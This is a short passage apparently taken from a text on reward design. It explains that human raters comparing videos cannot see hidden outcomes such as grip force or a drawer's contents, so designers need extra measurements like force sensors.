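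Checks also miss outcomes that the evaluator can't observe. A person ranking videos can't see how hard a robot arm presses on someone's skin, or whether a closed drawer is empty. If two attempts look the same, the person will rank them as equal, and a reward that also treats them as equal will pass the check. The designer needs another measurement, such as a force sensor reading or a look inside the drawer, because more videos from the same camera won't show the difference. But the designer has to suspect the problem first to know which measurement to add.
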